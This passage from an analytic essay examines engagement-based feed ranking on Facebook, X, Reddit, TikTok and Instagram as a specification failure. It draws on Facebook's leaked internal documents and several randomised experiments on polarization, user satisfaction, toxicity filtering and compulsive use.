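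The first warnings came from surveys that Facebook's data scientists ran repeatedly in the summer of 2018, in which many users felt that their feeds had got worse. Posts from close connections were an exception, because users found them more meaningful and the content was more trustworthy. That part of the change had done what Zuckerberg wanted, but according to Hagey and Horwitz, the effect of favouring comments and reshares outweighed it.

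In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that an article about things white people are guilty of saying had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race, while pieces on animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti had a reason to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher checked the idea that November and found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and that the pattern held across 13 other popular publishers and sites. This is a correlation, and grim news may attract both clicks and negative comments. Still, a publisher could gain traffic by provoking people.

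Political parties said they had already adapted to the change. One Polish party's social media team estimated that it had shifted their posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Parties have a reason to blame an algorithm for their own negativity, and the 80% figure is one team's estimate of its own posts. But the admission was unflattering, and several parties described the same incentive. This was the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, because the parties already wanted attention and could get it by posting what the new measure rewarded.

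Staff also found a problem with a part of the formula called "downstream MSI". When deciding whether to show someone a post, the system counted the comments and shares it predicted from that person, and added credit for those it predicted from others if people kept resharing the post. Suppose a user called Ana would barely react to a rumour about vaccines but might pass it on, and her friends' friends would then argue over it. Their predicted comments would make the rumour more likely to appear in Ana's feed. The formula was meant to strengthen her friendships, but it ranked the posts she saw partly by the behaviour of people she had never met. Internal researchers reported that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares.

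Early tests showed that lowering the downstream term for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending it to other subjects. By her account, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". This condition relied on the measure that was in doubt. Any repair that removed worthless comments would lower MSI, so a more effective repair was more likely to be rejected.

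Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal plan for a month-long test, describes three alternatives that staff proposed to compare in most of the countries Facebook considered at greatest risk of violence: slowing posts that were spreading quickly through reshares, demoting posts at least two reshares away from the original, and removing the downstream term for all subjects. Each would apply regardless of what a post said. The planners favoured this approach because Facebook's classifier for civic content missed a lot of material in those countries, so a repair limited to civic posts would miss it too. They wrote that demoting distant reshares had already reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia. The plan doesn't include results.

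Facebook penalized posts that it predicted were harmful, but a post could score so high that the penalty made little difference. A typical post scored a few hundred, according to Merrill and Oremus, and a penalty might cut its score in half. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion, so halving their scores would still leave them far above typical posts.

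### The cuts to the angry reaction

The best-documented fix changed how much an angry reaction counted. At launch it was worth 5 points, like the other reactions. Facebook cut all reactions to 4 points in 2018 and to 1.5 in 2020, then in September 2020 cut "angry" alone to zero and raised "love" to 2.

Before launch, one employee asked whether the weighting would favour controversial posts, and a colleague agreed that it might. By 2019 data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. The angry reaction was also an ambiguous signal. Zuckerberg once publicly suggested using it to express dislike, but users who did so would have been shown more of what they disliked.

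In July 2019 employees began to circulate a proposal to reduce the weight of several reactions, but Facebook dropped it at the last minute because managers were reluctant to rank some emotions above others. Their concern was reasonable, since protests against corrupt governments may depend on posts that make people angry, as one employee observed. But giving every emotional reaction five points was also a judgement, because it assumed that posts were more valuable when people reacted to them more strongly.

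After Facebook removed the angry emoji's weight in September 2020, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. Facebook stopped counting one-character comments in the same round of changes, so the emoji change may not explain all of the improvement. Even so, the company had kept a harmful weight for years and lost nothing measurable by removing it, which looks more like a specification failure than a conflict of interest. The downstream term is less clearly a specification failure, because Zuckerberg expected that changing it would involve a tradeoff he was unwilling to accept.

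Facebook could move faster when usage was at stake. It found in April 2018 that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by the end of September it was giving video more weight in 11 countries. Reducing the angry reaction's weight to zero took 14 months from the first proposal. A fall in daily users is easier to measure than a rise in hostility, which explains some of the difference in speed but probably not all of it.

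Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticizes Merrill and Oremus for implying that Facebook had singled out anger for promotion, when it had given all five new emojis the same weight. The objection is sound, given the volume of each reaction. A 2020 document puts angry reactions at 429 million a week, compared with 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. At 5 points each, angry reactions would have contributed about 2 billion points a week and love reactions 55 billion. Anger mattered because it was concentrated on particular posts, and even there comments could matter more. If all ten reactions to the argument about schools were angry, setting their weight to zero would reduce its score within the group from 250 to 225.

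### Leaked documents as evidence

Mosseri's announcement and Zuckerberg's statement of purpose were public. The weights, the surveys, the parties' complaints and the test results come from documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, took from the company. Her lawyers gave redacted copies to Congress, and a consortium of 17 news organisations obtained them. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin published 37 of the files in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, but withheld two notes from a series on MSI as too sensitive.

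The documents are strong evidence of what Facebook did and what its staff believed, since employees wrote them for one another and had little reason to make the company look bad. Facebook also confirmed some of the facts, including the zero weight for anger. The documents are weaker evidence of causes, because the published accounts often omit how much a test reduced misinformation, or the survey question and figures behind a finding that users were less happy with their feeds. Haugen also chose which documents to copy, and employees disputed each other's memos in the comments.

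Facebook defended the change in a 2021 memo to staff, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*. It said that research on well-being had driven the decision and that it had since refined the measure. It also argued that Americans had been growing more divided for decades before social media existed, that polarization had fallen in some other countries where many people use social media, and that divisive material also circulates on messaging apps that don't rank anything. A spokeswoman added that the new measure, meaningful social interactions (MSI), was not a "sea change", because ranking had already counted likes, comments and shares, and that Facebook had tested three versions before launch.

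Most of the memo responds to the charge that Facebook is the main cause of political division. Facebook's own researchers had made a much narrower claim, that a measure intended to reward friendly contact was also rewarding hostility. The memo comes closest to addressing that claim when it concedes that the change made people more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views. It also states that hate speech had fallen to about 0.05% of content on the platform, but most of what the parties and publishers described was not hate speech and broke no rule.

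### The 2020 election experiments

During the 2020 American election, outside academics had a rare chance to test the feed in collaboration with Meta, Facebook's parent company, which provided funding and data. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned consenting Facebook and Instagram users to either a reverse-chronological feed or the usual ranking from 24 September to 23 December.

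People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active on them. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw less content that was uncivil or contained slurs. The experiment found no significant effect on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other.

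A companion experiment, also led by Andrew Guess, bears more directly on the 2018 decision because it reduced the number of reshared posts people saw. Reshares amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions, according to the paper's title as listed in the Niskanen Center's interview with Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* A third experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. They saw less uncivil language and more content from the other political side, but none of eight measures of attitude changed detectably.

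In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that the first experiment, by Guess and colleagues, did not test Facebook's usual ranked feed. Meta had introduced 63 emergency "break glass" changes around the 2020 election, some designed to demote untrustworthy news. In a separate Meta dataset covering more than a thousand news sources, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% from 3 November and stayed lower until early March 2021. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, but the temporary changes might explain much of that gap.

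For every 100 untrustworthy items in the chronological feed, the ranked feed contains about 59. As a rough correction, undoing a 24% cut would raise the 59 to about 78, so the ranked feed would still contain 22% fewer untrustworthy items than the chronological feed, instead of 41% fewer. The correction would be smaller because the emergency measures were not in force for the first 40 days of the experiment. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently. Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets for factual accuracy, while Guess and colleagues counted anything posted by accounts with two or more reports against them. The objection therefore gives more reason to doubt the size of the ranked feed's advantage than its existence.

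*Science*, which had published the study, printed the objection with an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, Guess and colleagues replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the ranking in use at the time, and that their paper had warned that a different ranking might give different results. They said their conclusions stood. Meta said it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, agreed that Facebook had announced them publicly but said the researchers had not discussed them much.

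The reply is correct about what the experiment compared, but that comparison limits what anyone can conclude about the 2018 formula. Facebook had also been repairing the formula before the emergency measures began. It had removed the downstream term from civic and health posts in the spring, cut the weight of every reaction, and set the weight of the anger reaction to zero at about the time the experiment started. The users who kept the ranked feed therefore saw a different version from the one that publishers and parties had complained about in 2018 and 2019.

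### Why the null result doesn't settle the matter

Facebook adopted MSI to strengthen relationships and improve well-being, so even a flawless experiment on political attitudes would not settle whether it was a good objective. A feed could fail at that purpose by making people argue with their neighbours about schools every evening, without changing their opinion of the other party. The surveys from summer 2018 come closer to testing the purpose. Their results were unfavourable to MSI, even though comments, which MSI rewarded, were doing better than before. That fits the pattern of a specification failure, although Facebook has not published the figures.

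The experiments also could not measure the harm that the parties described. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, a study of Twitter, notes that ranking can change what people write as well as what they see. If a Polish party makes 80% of its posts negative because the ranked feed rewards them, a follower with a chronological feed gets the same posts in a different order. The change affects both groups in the experiment, so comparing them doesn't show it. To detect it, Facebook would have to change the ranking for a whole country and observe how parties and publishers responded.

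To test whether a comment should be worth 30 points, researchers would compare feeds that weight comments at 30, 10 and 0, then ask users whether they were glad of what they had seen. Facebook's internal tests were closer to this design than the published experiments were. A chronological feed is the wrong comparison for judging the weights. It favors the most recent posts, and so the people who post most often, which is also a poor proxy for friendship.

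The null results count against the claim that Facebook's ranking was making its users markedly more partisan from month to month. Facebook's critics have often said something close to that, but the company has the better evidence on this point for the United States in late 2020. However, three months is a short time to change the feelings of adults who have followed politics for years, and later experiments on other feeds have found some effects on attitudes.

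The results are also becoming dated. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, argues that nobody can repeat these experiments because the feeds have changed so much since 2020. In August 2021 Facebook said it would expand tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said the drawbacks of engagement measures outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. The company's data scientists had been saying roughly the same thing since 2018. News has since become less prominent on Facebook, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025).

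As of March 2026, Meta says in its public description of the feed that it uses thousands of signals to predict what each user will find most interesting. "Interesting" is a more modest aim than "meaningful", and an argument about schools could easily meet it. Whether that argument would still outrank a post about a friend's new job depends on the weights. Facebook was keeping these secret in 2021, and the public knows the 2018 weights only because an employee copied them.

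## What X's feed selects and what its users say they want

Outsiders have found X's feed easier to study than Facebook's, partly because in 2023 X let every user choose between a ranked feed and a reverse-chronological one. Researchers could compare the two without X's help, often by paying volunteers to install a browser extension, a small program that can read or alter a web page before the user sees it.

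### Asking users about every post

In February 2023, when X was still called Twitter, Smitha Milli and colleagues audited the feeds of 806 American users for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. A browser extension collected the first ten posts in each person's ranked feed and covered the page so that nobody could read them early. The researchers also fetched the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each post, they said what emotions the author was expressing, how the post made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. If a post was political, they also judged whether it leaned left or right and whether it was hostile to a political side.

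The ranked posts expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD, and more animosity towards political opponents, by 0.24 SD. Among political posts alone, the gap in anger was 0.75 SD. After reading ranked posts, people felt worse about the other political side (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08 SD). The researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, label the posts and got broadly the same results, so the differences do not depend only on how sensitive the readers were.

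Overall, users said they valued the ranked posts slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 SD, but they valued the ranked political posts less than the chronological political posts, by 0.18 SD. If the ratings of two groups of posts form bell curves 0.06 SD apart, a random post from the higher-rated group will be rated above a random post from the other about 52% of the time. This rises to 55% at 0.18 SD and 63% at 0.47 SD.

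Twitter's own randomised tests had already shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. The audit adds a measure of what users said they wanted, which is needed to identify a specification failure. The ranking of political posts was such a failure, because it gave users more of what held their attention and less of what they said they wanted. The feed as a whole narrowly avoided failure, scoring 0.06 SD higher on this measure than a feed that put the newest post first. That is a small improvement for a system that predicted ten kinds of engagement for each post.

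The ranked feed left readers a little happier (0.12 SD), but also angrier (0.27 SD), sadder and more anxious. The researchers had predicted that it would leave people happier and less angry, reasoning that companies test their rankings for retention and that people return to what makes them feel good. YouTube's defence of long-term use as a proxy relies on similar reasoning.

The audit's participants were younger than Twitter's users in general and more likely to be Democrats. They assessed twenty posts one by one, which people don't normally do, and some may have said they disliked angry posts because that was the respectable answer. The ranking also affects the chronological feed used as the baseline, because people follow accounts that the ranking has shown them and authors learn to write what it promotes. The measured gap between the two feeds is therefore probably too small.

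### A feed built from stated preferences

If engagement is the wrong target, a feed could instead rank posts by what users say they want. The researchers simulated such a feed with the answers they already had. They scored each post 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then selected the ten highest-scoring posts, breaking ties at random. These posts were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the ones Twitter's ranking selected, and they made people happier.

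However, nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing posts by the other side. Suppose a Democrat's ranked feed has three posts attacking Democrats and three attacking Republicans, and her chronological feed has no attacks. She says she wants to see the attacks on Republicans but not the attacks on Democrats. Her simulated feed then has half as many hostile posts as her ranked feed, but it keeps every attack on Republicans and shows her less of what Republicans think. The simulated feed did not differ significantly from Twitter's ranking in how it made users feel about either side.

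Research on Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues had found that ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group, compared with ranking by engagement. The audit found the opposite for politics. This complicates the idea that a company should simply serve users' reflective preferences, which Kleinberg and colleagues treat as a person's real ones. People may still endorse favouring their own party after thinking about it, in which case measuring their preferences better would not remove the bias. A stated-preference feed could then give users what they want on reflection and still fail by the public's standard.

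Instead of breaking ties at random, the researchers tried putting posts without political hostility first. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing people's exposure to their own side. The tie-breaking rule can have such a large effect because users could give only three answers, so many posts have the same score. But the rule is a second objective that the users did not choose, and someone at the platform would have to decide on it and defend it.

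The simulation also had only about twenty posts per person, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. A user might welcome civil posts from the other side if the pool contained any. A real platform has a much larger pool but far fewer survey answers, so it would have to predict most of the answers, and those predictions can be weak.

### Switching the ranking on and off

The audit measured people's reactions to single posts, not whether weeks of ranked posts change what they think. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this with 4,965 active American users in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned each participant to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the experiment measured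 the effects of both switching the ranking on for people who had been without it and switching it off for people who were used to it.

Switching on the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (SD) and moved political opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. An index of all the questions about policy and current events moved 0.12 SD in the conservative direction. The change seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved.

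Switching the ranking off did not reverse this effect. A reversal would have moved the index about 0.12 SD in the liberal direction, but it barely changed. A small sample can't explain this, since this half of the experiment had about three times as many participants as the other. Neither switching the ranking on nor switching it off had a significant effect on party loyalty or affective polarization.

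Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. After seven weeks, 11.7% of those who had switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account from the study's list, against 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. The chronological feed would also show those who had switched 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those who had not. A person can therefore turn off the ranking and still see posts from accounts it introduced. If this explanation is right, experiments that switch a ranking off, including Meta's in 2020, underestimate its influence, because some of that influence remains in the list of accounts people follow.

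The explanation is plausible but incomplete. No participant switched the ranking on and then off again, which would have tested the explanation directly. People who choose a chronological feed may also differ from those who accept the default, perhaps because they like to be in control, and may react differently to the same posts. The asymmetry remained after the researchers reweighted the two groups to match on age, education and other recorded traits, but they could not adjust for personality.

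### Failure, side effect or intention

An extension also recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for several hundred of the participants. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one, while the share of liberal posts differed less, at 32.0% and 33.0%. The ranked feed also had more posts from political activists and fewer from news organisations, which made up 11.3% of its posts, compared with 26.7% in the chronological feed.

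The ranking served X's engagement objective, and whether it failed in other ways depends on the standard used to judge it. A shift in opinion to the right isn't in itself a malfunction, and anyone who calls it one would have to say the same of an equal shift to the left. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on life satisfaction, and they did not ask users whether they were glad to have seen the posts in their feeds. The loss of news is easier to count as a failure by the public's standard, since people on the left and right both have reason to want informed voters, but it is a failure by X's standard only if X also wanted its users to be informed.

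The ranking's tilt towards conservative activists over newspapers could also be a side effect that nobody intended and the objective didn't account for. The ranking adds up predicted actions such as replies and likes, so it promotes any group whose posts attract more of them. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. If conservative activists were better than newspapers at getting reactions, the ranking would favour them even with no instruction about politics.

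A third possibility is that Elon Musk, X's owner, was content with the result. He had owned the company for more than six months when the experiment began, and he endorsed Trump a year later. Gauthier and colleagues note that a feed's effects can depend on its owner's preferences. If Musk welcomed the tilt, it was not a failure by his standard, and the case is better classed as a conflict of interest. However, an earlier study they cite found that Twitter's ranked feed already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, under different ownership. At least part of the tilt may therefore come from engagement ranking itself.

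The published evidence can't distinguish between the last two explanations, but X could by comparing how it ranked conservative and liberal posts with the same predicted engagement. If they ranked equally high, the tilt was a by-product of what people react to. If the conservative posts ranked higher, some other part of the system was promoting them. The answer might be different today, since X has moved to a newer ranking model.

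### Changing one kind of content

Ranked and chronological feeds differ in many ways, including the age of the posts, the share of news and the number of posts from strangers. To measure the effect of hostile political content, researchers have to change only that content. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, using a browser extension that reordered X's ranked feed as people used it. *Science* published a version of the paper in 2025.

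The extension intercepted the posts that X sent to the browser and passed them to the researchers' server. There, a language model checked each political post for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and about one in ten of the posts that participants saw met this definition. The server then returned the feed in a new order. The feed took about three seconds longer than usual to open for all participants, including the control groups, whose feeds the researchers did not rearrange.

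The experiment ran during the 2024 American election campaign with 1,256 participants. After three days of ordinary use, one group spent a week with hostile posts pushed far down the feed, and another spent it with extra hostile posts added from other participants' feeds. Each group had its own control group. People rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Seeing fewer hostile posts raised the rating by 2.11 points, and seeing more lowered it by 2.48. The researchers equate the size of each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarization. In surveys shown in the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey.

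These results show that the content of a feed can change how people feel about the other party. Neither the Meta experiments nor Gauthier and colleagues found this when they swapped whole feeds, but the findings are compatible because a chronological feed can also be full of hostile posts. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be almost zero. The first treatment pushed down an average of 85 hostile posts per person per day and the second added only 11, yet the two effects were about the same size. Perhaps adding a hostile post affects people more than pushing one down, or perhaps one of the estimates is wrong.

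The 2024 preprint reports no significant change in engagement, which is weaker than finding that engagement did not change. The like rate was 4.15% among people who saw fewer hostile posts and 4.96% in the control group, and the reshare rates were 0.46% and 0.74%. The researchers say that the differences were consistently in the expected direction and that a larger study might detect an effect, though probably a small one. A company that saw likes fall by a sixth would want a larger test before concluding that the change did not reduce engagement.

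Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This complicates the usual explanation that engagement ranking promotes hostility because hostility attracts engagement. The ranking might instead promote political posts in general, including hostile ones in proportion to their share of the total. But the 2023 audit found that political posts in the ranked feed were much angrier than those in the chronological feed. The weight on replies may explain some of the difference. In the weights that X disclosed in 2023, one reply counted for as much as 27 likes, so a post that provokes arguments could rank high without being especially popular.

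### Five alternative rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much larger and longer experiment. They invited other researchers to design better rankings, had experts judge the entries, and chose three winners. They added two rankings of their own, built on classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google that helped fund the study. Their extension altered Facebook, X and Reddit for 9,386 Americans between September 2024 and February 2025.

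Two of the rankings only reordered the posts and comments the platform had sent. "Uprank Bridging" moved up those that showed compassion, curiosity, respect, reasoning and similar qualities. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" did the same and also moved down insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage. The other three brought in new posts. "Challenging Stereotypes" replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts in which people departed from their political side's usual views, as when a liberal is sceptical about immigration. "Diverse Approval" replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. "Add News" inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum.

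The rankings also relied on proxies. The researchers had planned to reward nuance, but before the experiment began they found that their nuance classifier mostly measured comment length, so they dropped it.

Across all five rankings, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD, which was statistically significant but very small. The abstract also reports that the gap in warmth between people's own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40, but this was significant only at the 10% level. The change seems to have come partly from people feeling cooler towards their own party and partly from feeling warmer towards the other. Affective polarization is itself a proxy, and it can fall even when people think less of both parties.

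According to the paper's subtitle, polarization can be reduced "without sacrificing engagement". The table shows each ranking's effect on polarization, daily minutes of use and an index of how good people's recent experiences on the platforms had been. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Polarization (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) | User experience (SD) |
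|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 | −0.010 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 | −0.068* |

None of the five rankings increased use of all three platforms. The two that clearly reduced polarization each reduced time on Facebook by about 22 seconds a day, nearly 7% of the average of five and a half minutes or so that participants spent there daily on their computers. Facebook's managers would regard that as a sacrifice, given that YouTube launched a new ranker for a gain of 0.21% on its own metric.

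The claim holds up better on X. The ranking tested in "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" reduced polarization and increased time on X by about 16%. It also increased likes, shares and other actions there. If this result is sound, X's own ranking served neither the public nor the company's interest in keeping people on the site, which would make it look more like a specification failure than a conflict of interest. Stray and colleagues similarly conclude that nobody should assume every platform has already found the best available trade-off between business and social good.

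The headline figures for time warrant more caution than the figures in the table. Stray and colleagues report changes of −0.37 minutes on Facebook, +0.32 on X and −0.20 on Reddit, and describe them as averages over all five rankings. But these figures match the paper's separate results for the two bridging rankings to within about a thousandth of a minute. A simple average of all five gives −0.29, +0.13 and −0.12, so the gain on X is less than half the reported one.

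The way the analysis matched people may be the cause. It compared users who had joined on the same day and whose treatment began on the same day. Control users never started a treatment, so the researchers set their start date to the September day when the first rankings began, or to 14 days after enrollment if that was later. The other three rankings began in October, so they would have had few control users to compare against. The polarization figure comes from a simpler analysis and does agree with the average of the five.

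The new feeds lowered users' scores on the experience index by 0.038 SD overall, a larger fall than the one in polarization. The index measures whether people had a meaningful connection on a platform, learned something useful, had an experience that affected them badly, or saw content they thought was bad for the world. "Add News" and "Challenging Stereotypes" accounted for most of the fall. Both added posts from accounts that people did not follow, and "Add News" may have given them more bad news during a bitter election. It also did not improve their knowledge of the news. The combination of reordering and demotion looks like the best of the five, because it reduced polarization without clearly worsening users' experience, though its effect was not statistically distinguishable from that of "Uprank Bridging" alone.

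All these results are limited by their reliance on extensions, which work on computers, while most people use social media on phones. Extensions can usually rearrange only the few dozen posts that the platform has already chosen, and they don't change what anyone writes. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a whole platform adopted such a ranking, because politicians and journalists would adapt to the new rewards. That is reasonable, since Polish and Spanish parties adapted to Facebook's rewards. But people writing posts would also learn to imitate whatever the classifiers counted as compassion or respect. They had no reason to try during the six-month test, which involved only a few thousand scattered users.

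### Hiding toxic posts altogether

In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) tested hiding hostile posts on Facebook, X and Reddit, a stronger remedy than moving them down the feed. For six weeks, their extension hid any post or comment that Jigsaw's classifier predicted at least a third of human raters would call toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or likely to drive someone out of a conversation. Some people in the control group saw everything, while others had a similar share of posts hidden at random so that the researchers could separate the effect of hiding toxic posts from the effect of hiding posts in general.

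Among people whose feeds had no toxic posts, self-reported symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 SD compared with the control group, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding random posts had no such effect. The increase was similar in two rounds of the experiment, during the 2024 election campaign and in 2025, and symptoms were still higher six weeks after the main survey.

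The researchers think that toxic posts are often part of people's social lives. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD among those with filtered feeds. The harm was greater for people whose feeds had more posts from their peers, and it was close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where users gather around topics rather than friendships. Most of the hidden toxic political posts whose side the researchers could identify came from the user's own side. This fits the simulated stated-preference feed, in which people chose to keep attacks on their opponents. People may want those posts partly because their friends write them.

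If the finding is right, the filter was meant as a repair but is itself a specification failure. It removed text that raters would call toxic, as its designers specified, but the people it was meant to protect felt worse. The classifier scores the words of a post, so an angry message from a cousin can get the same score as one from a stranger.

An effect of 0.15 SD is large to accept from one small sample, so there is good reason to wait for a second study. The paper is a working paper, and its main analysis includes 664 of the 1,394 people who enrolled, though the dropouts were not concentrated in either group. The result is also hard to square with the larger experiments. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being from any of their five rankings, including the one that demoted toxic posts, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out a change of 0.15 SD on their own scale.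 Piccardi and colleagues found that people felt less angry and sad while reading a feed with fewer hostile posts. The three results could all be true, because demoting a post differs from hiding it and a general well-being questionnaire differs from a clinical screening test.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite strong evidence that hateful posts lead to violence against minorities, so they do not conclude that platforms should leave toxic content alone. They suggest that platforms could put a warning on toxic posts and let users decide whether to open them, or moderate posts from friends more lightly than those from influencers and institutions. Their experiment tested neither idea. A platform that tried the second would need to know which accounts a user regards as friends, and would probably have to infer this from clicks, replies and likes.

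## Compulsive use and harmful sequences on TikTok and Instagram

In the experiments on X and Facebook, researchers mostly changed which posts people saw and then asked them how they felt. On TikTok and Instagram, the main complaints concern how long people keep watching and how often the feed repeats a theme. In the first case, the company counts time spent as success although users would like to spend less. In the second, the recommender counts attention to distressing videos as a sign that the user wants more of them. The two failures can occur separately. A teenager may lose three hours a night to cookery videos without seeing anything distressing, while a daily time limit would do almost nothing for one who watches for fifteen minutes and sees little except videos about self-harm.

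### Minutes that people would rather not have spent

Economists can test for overuse by offering people limits on their future app use, without asking whether they feel addicted. Someone who uses an app exactly as much as they want has no reason to accept a limit on tomorrow's use, since it can only remove options. People who choose limits that later stop them must have expected to use the app more than they thought they should. Kleinberg and colleagues model this inner conflict.

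Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, ran this test on about 2,000 American owners of Android phones in 2020. Their app recorded the time each person spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. One randomly chosen group could set daily limits for each app, with no reward for doing so. Over twelve weeks, this group used these apps for 22 fewer minutes a day than the control group, a reduction of about 16%.

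The researchers offered another randomly chosen group $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day during the offer. It was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, which suggests that part of the earlier use was habit. Allcott and colleagues fitted a model of habit and temptation to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of the time people spend on these apps.

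The 22-minute reduction is firmer evidence than the 31% estimate, which depends on assumptions about how habits form and how well people foresee them. The participants had also volunteered to let researchers track their phones during the first year of the pandemic, and TikTok was not among the apps studied. Even so, a company that judged its products by minutes of use would have counted the limit tool as a 16% loss, although the participants had chosen to cut that time.

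Use can also overstate a platform's value to people with perfect self-control, if they stay only because everyone else is there. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) tested this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, with more than 1,000 American college students. On average, users wanted $59 to deactivate TikTok for four weeks while other students kept their accounts, and $47 to do the same with Instagram. But if accounts across the university, including their own, would be deactivated, the average user was willing to pay $28 to make that happen for TikTok and $10 for Instagram.

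The first question alone implies that TikTok gives each student $59 of value for the month, while the second implies a loss of $28. The researchers estimate that 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users would be better off if the platform did not exist. However, students are unusually exposed to what their classmates do, and few had ever experienced the platform-free world they were asked to value. The result also isn't evidence that the ranking is flawed, because a feed that served each student perfectly, given that the others were on it, could still keep them all on a platform they would be better off without.

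### From a pause to a stream of similar videos

TikTok's "For You" feed plays one video after another, so it records how long the user watches each one, even if the user never presses anything. Viewing time doesn't show whether a person watched a sad video for longer because it described her own situation, because she was worried about the speaker, or because she couldn't look away.

This can build up quickly, even in a simple model. Suppose 5% of a teenager's videos are about sadness, and she watches each of these for 20 seconds and every other video for 10. If the feed gives each topic a share of tomorrow's videos equal to its share of today's viewing time, sad videos will make up about 10% of the feed the next day, then 17%, 30%, 46% and 63%, even though her response to each video has not changed. The system correctly predicts throughout that she will watch sad videos for longer, so more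 accurate predictions would only lead it to find the pattern sooner.

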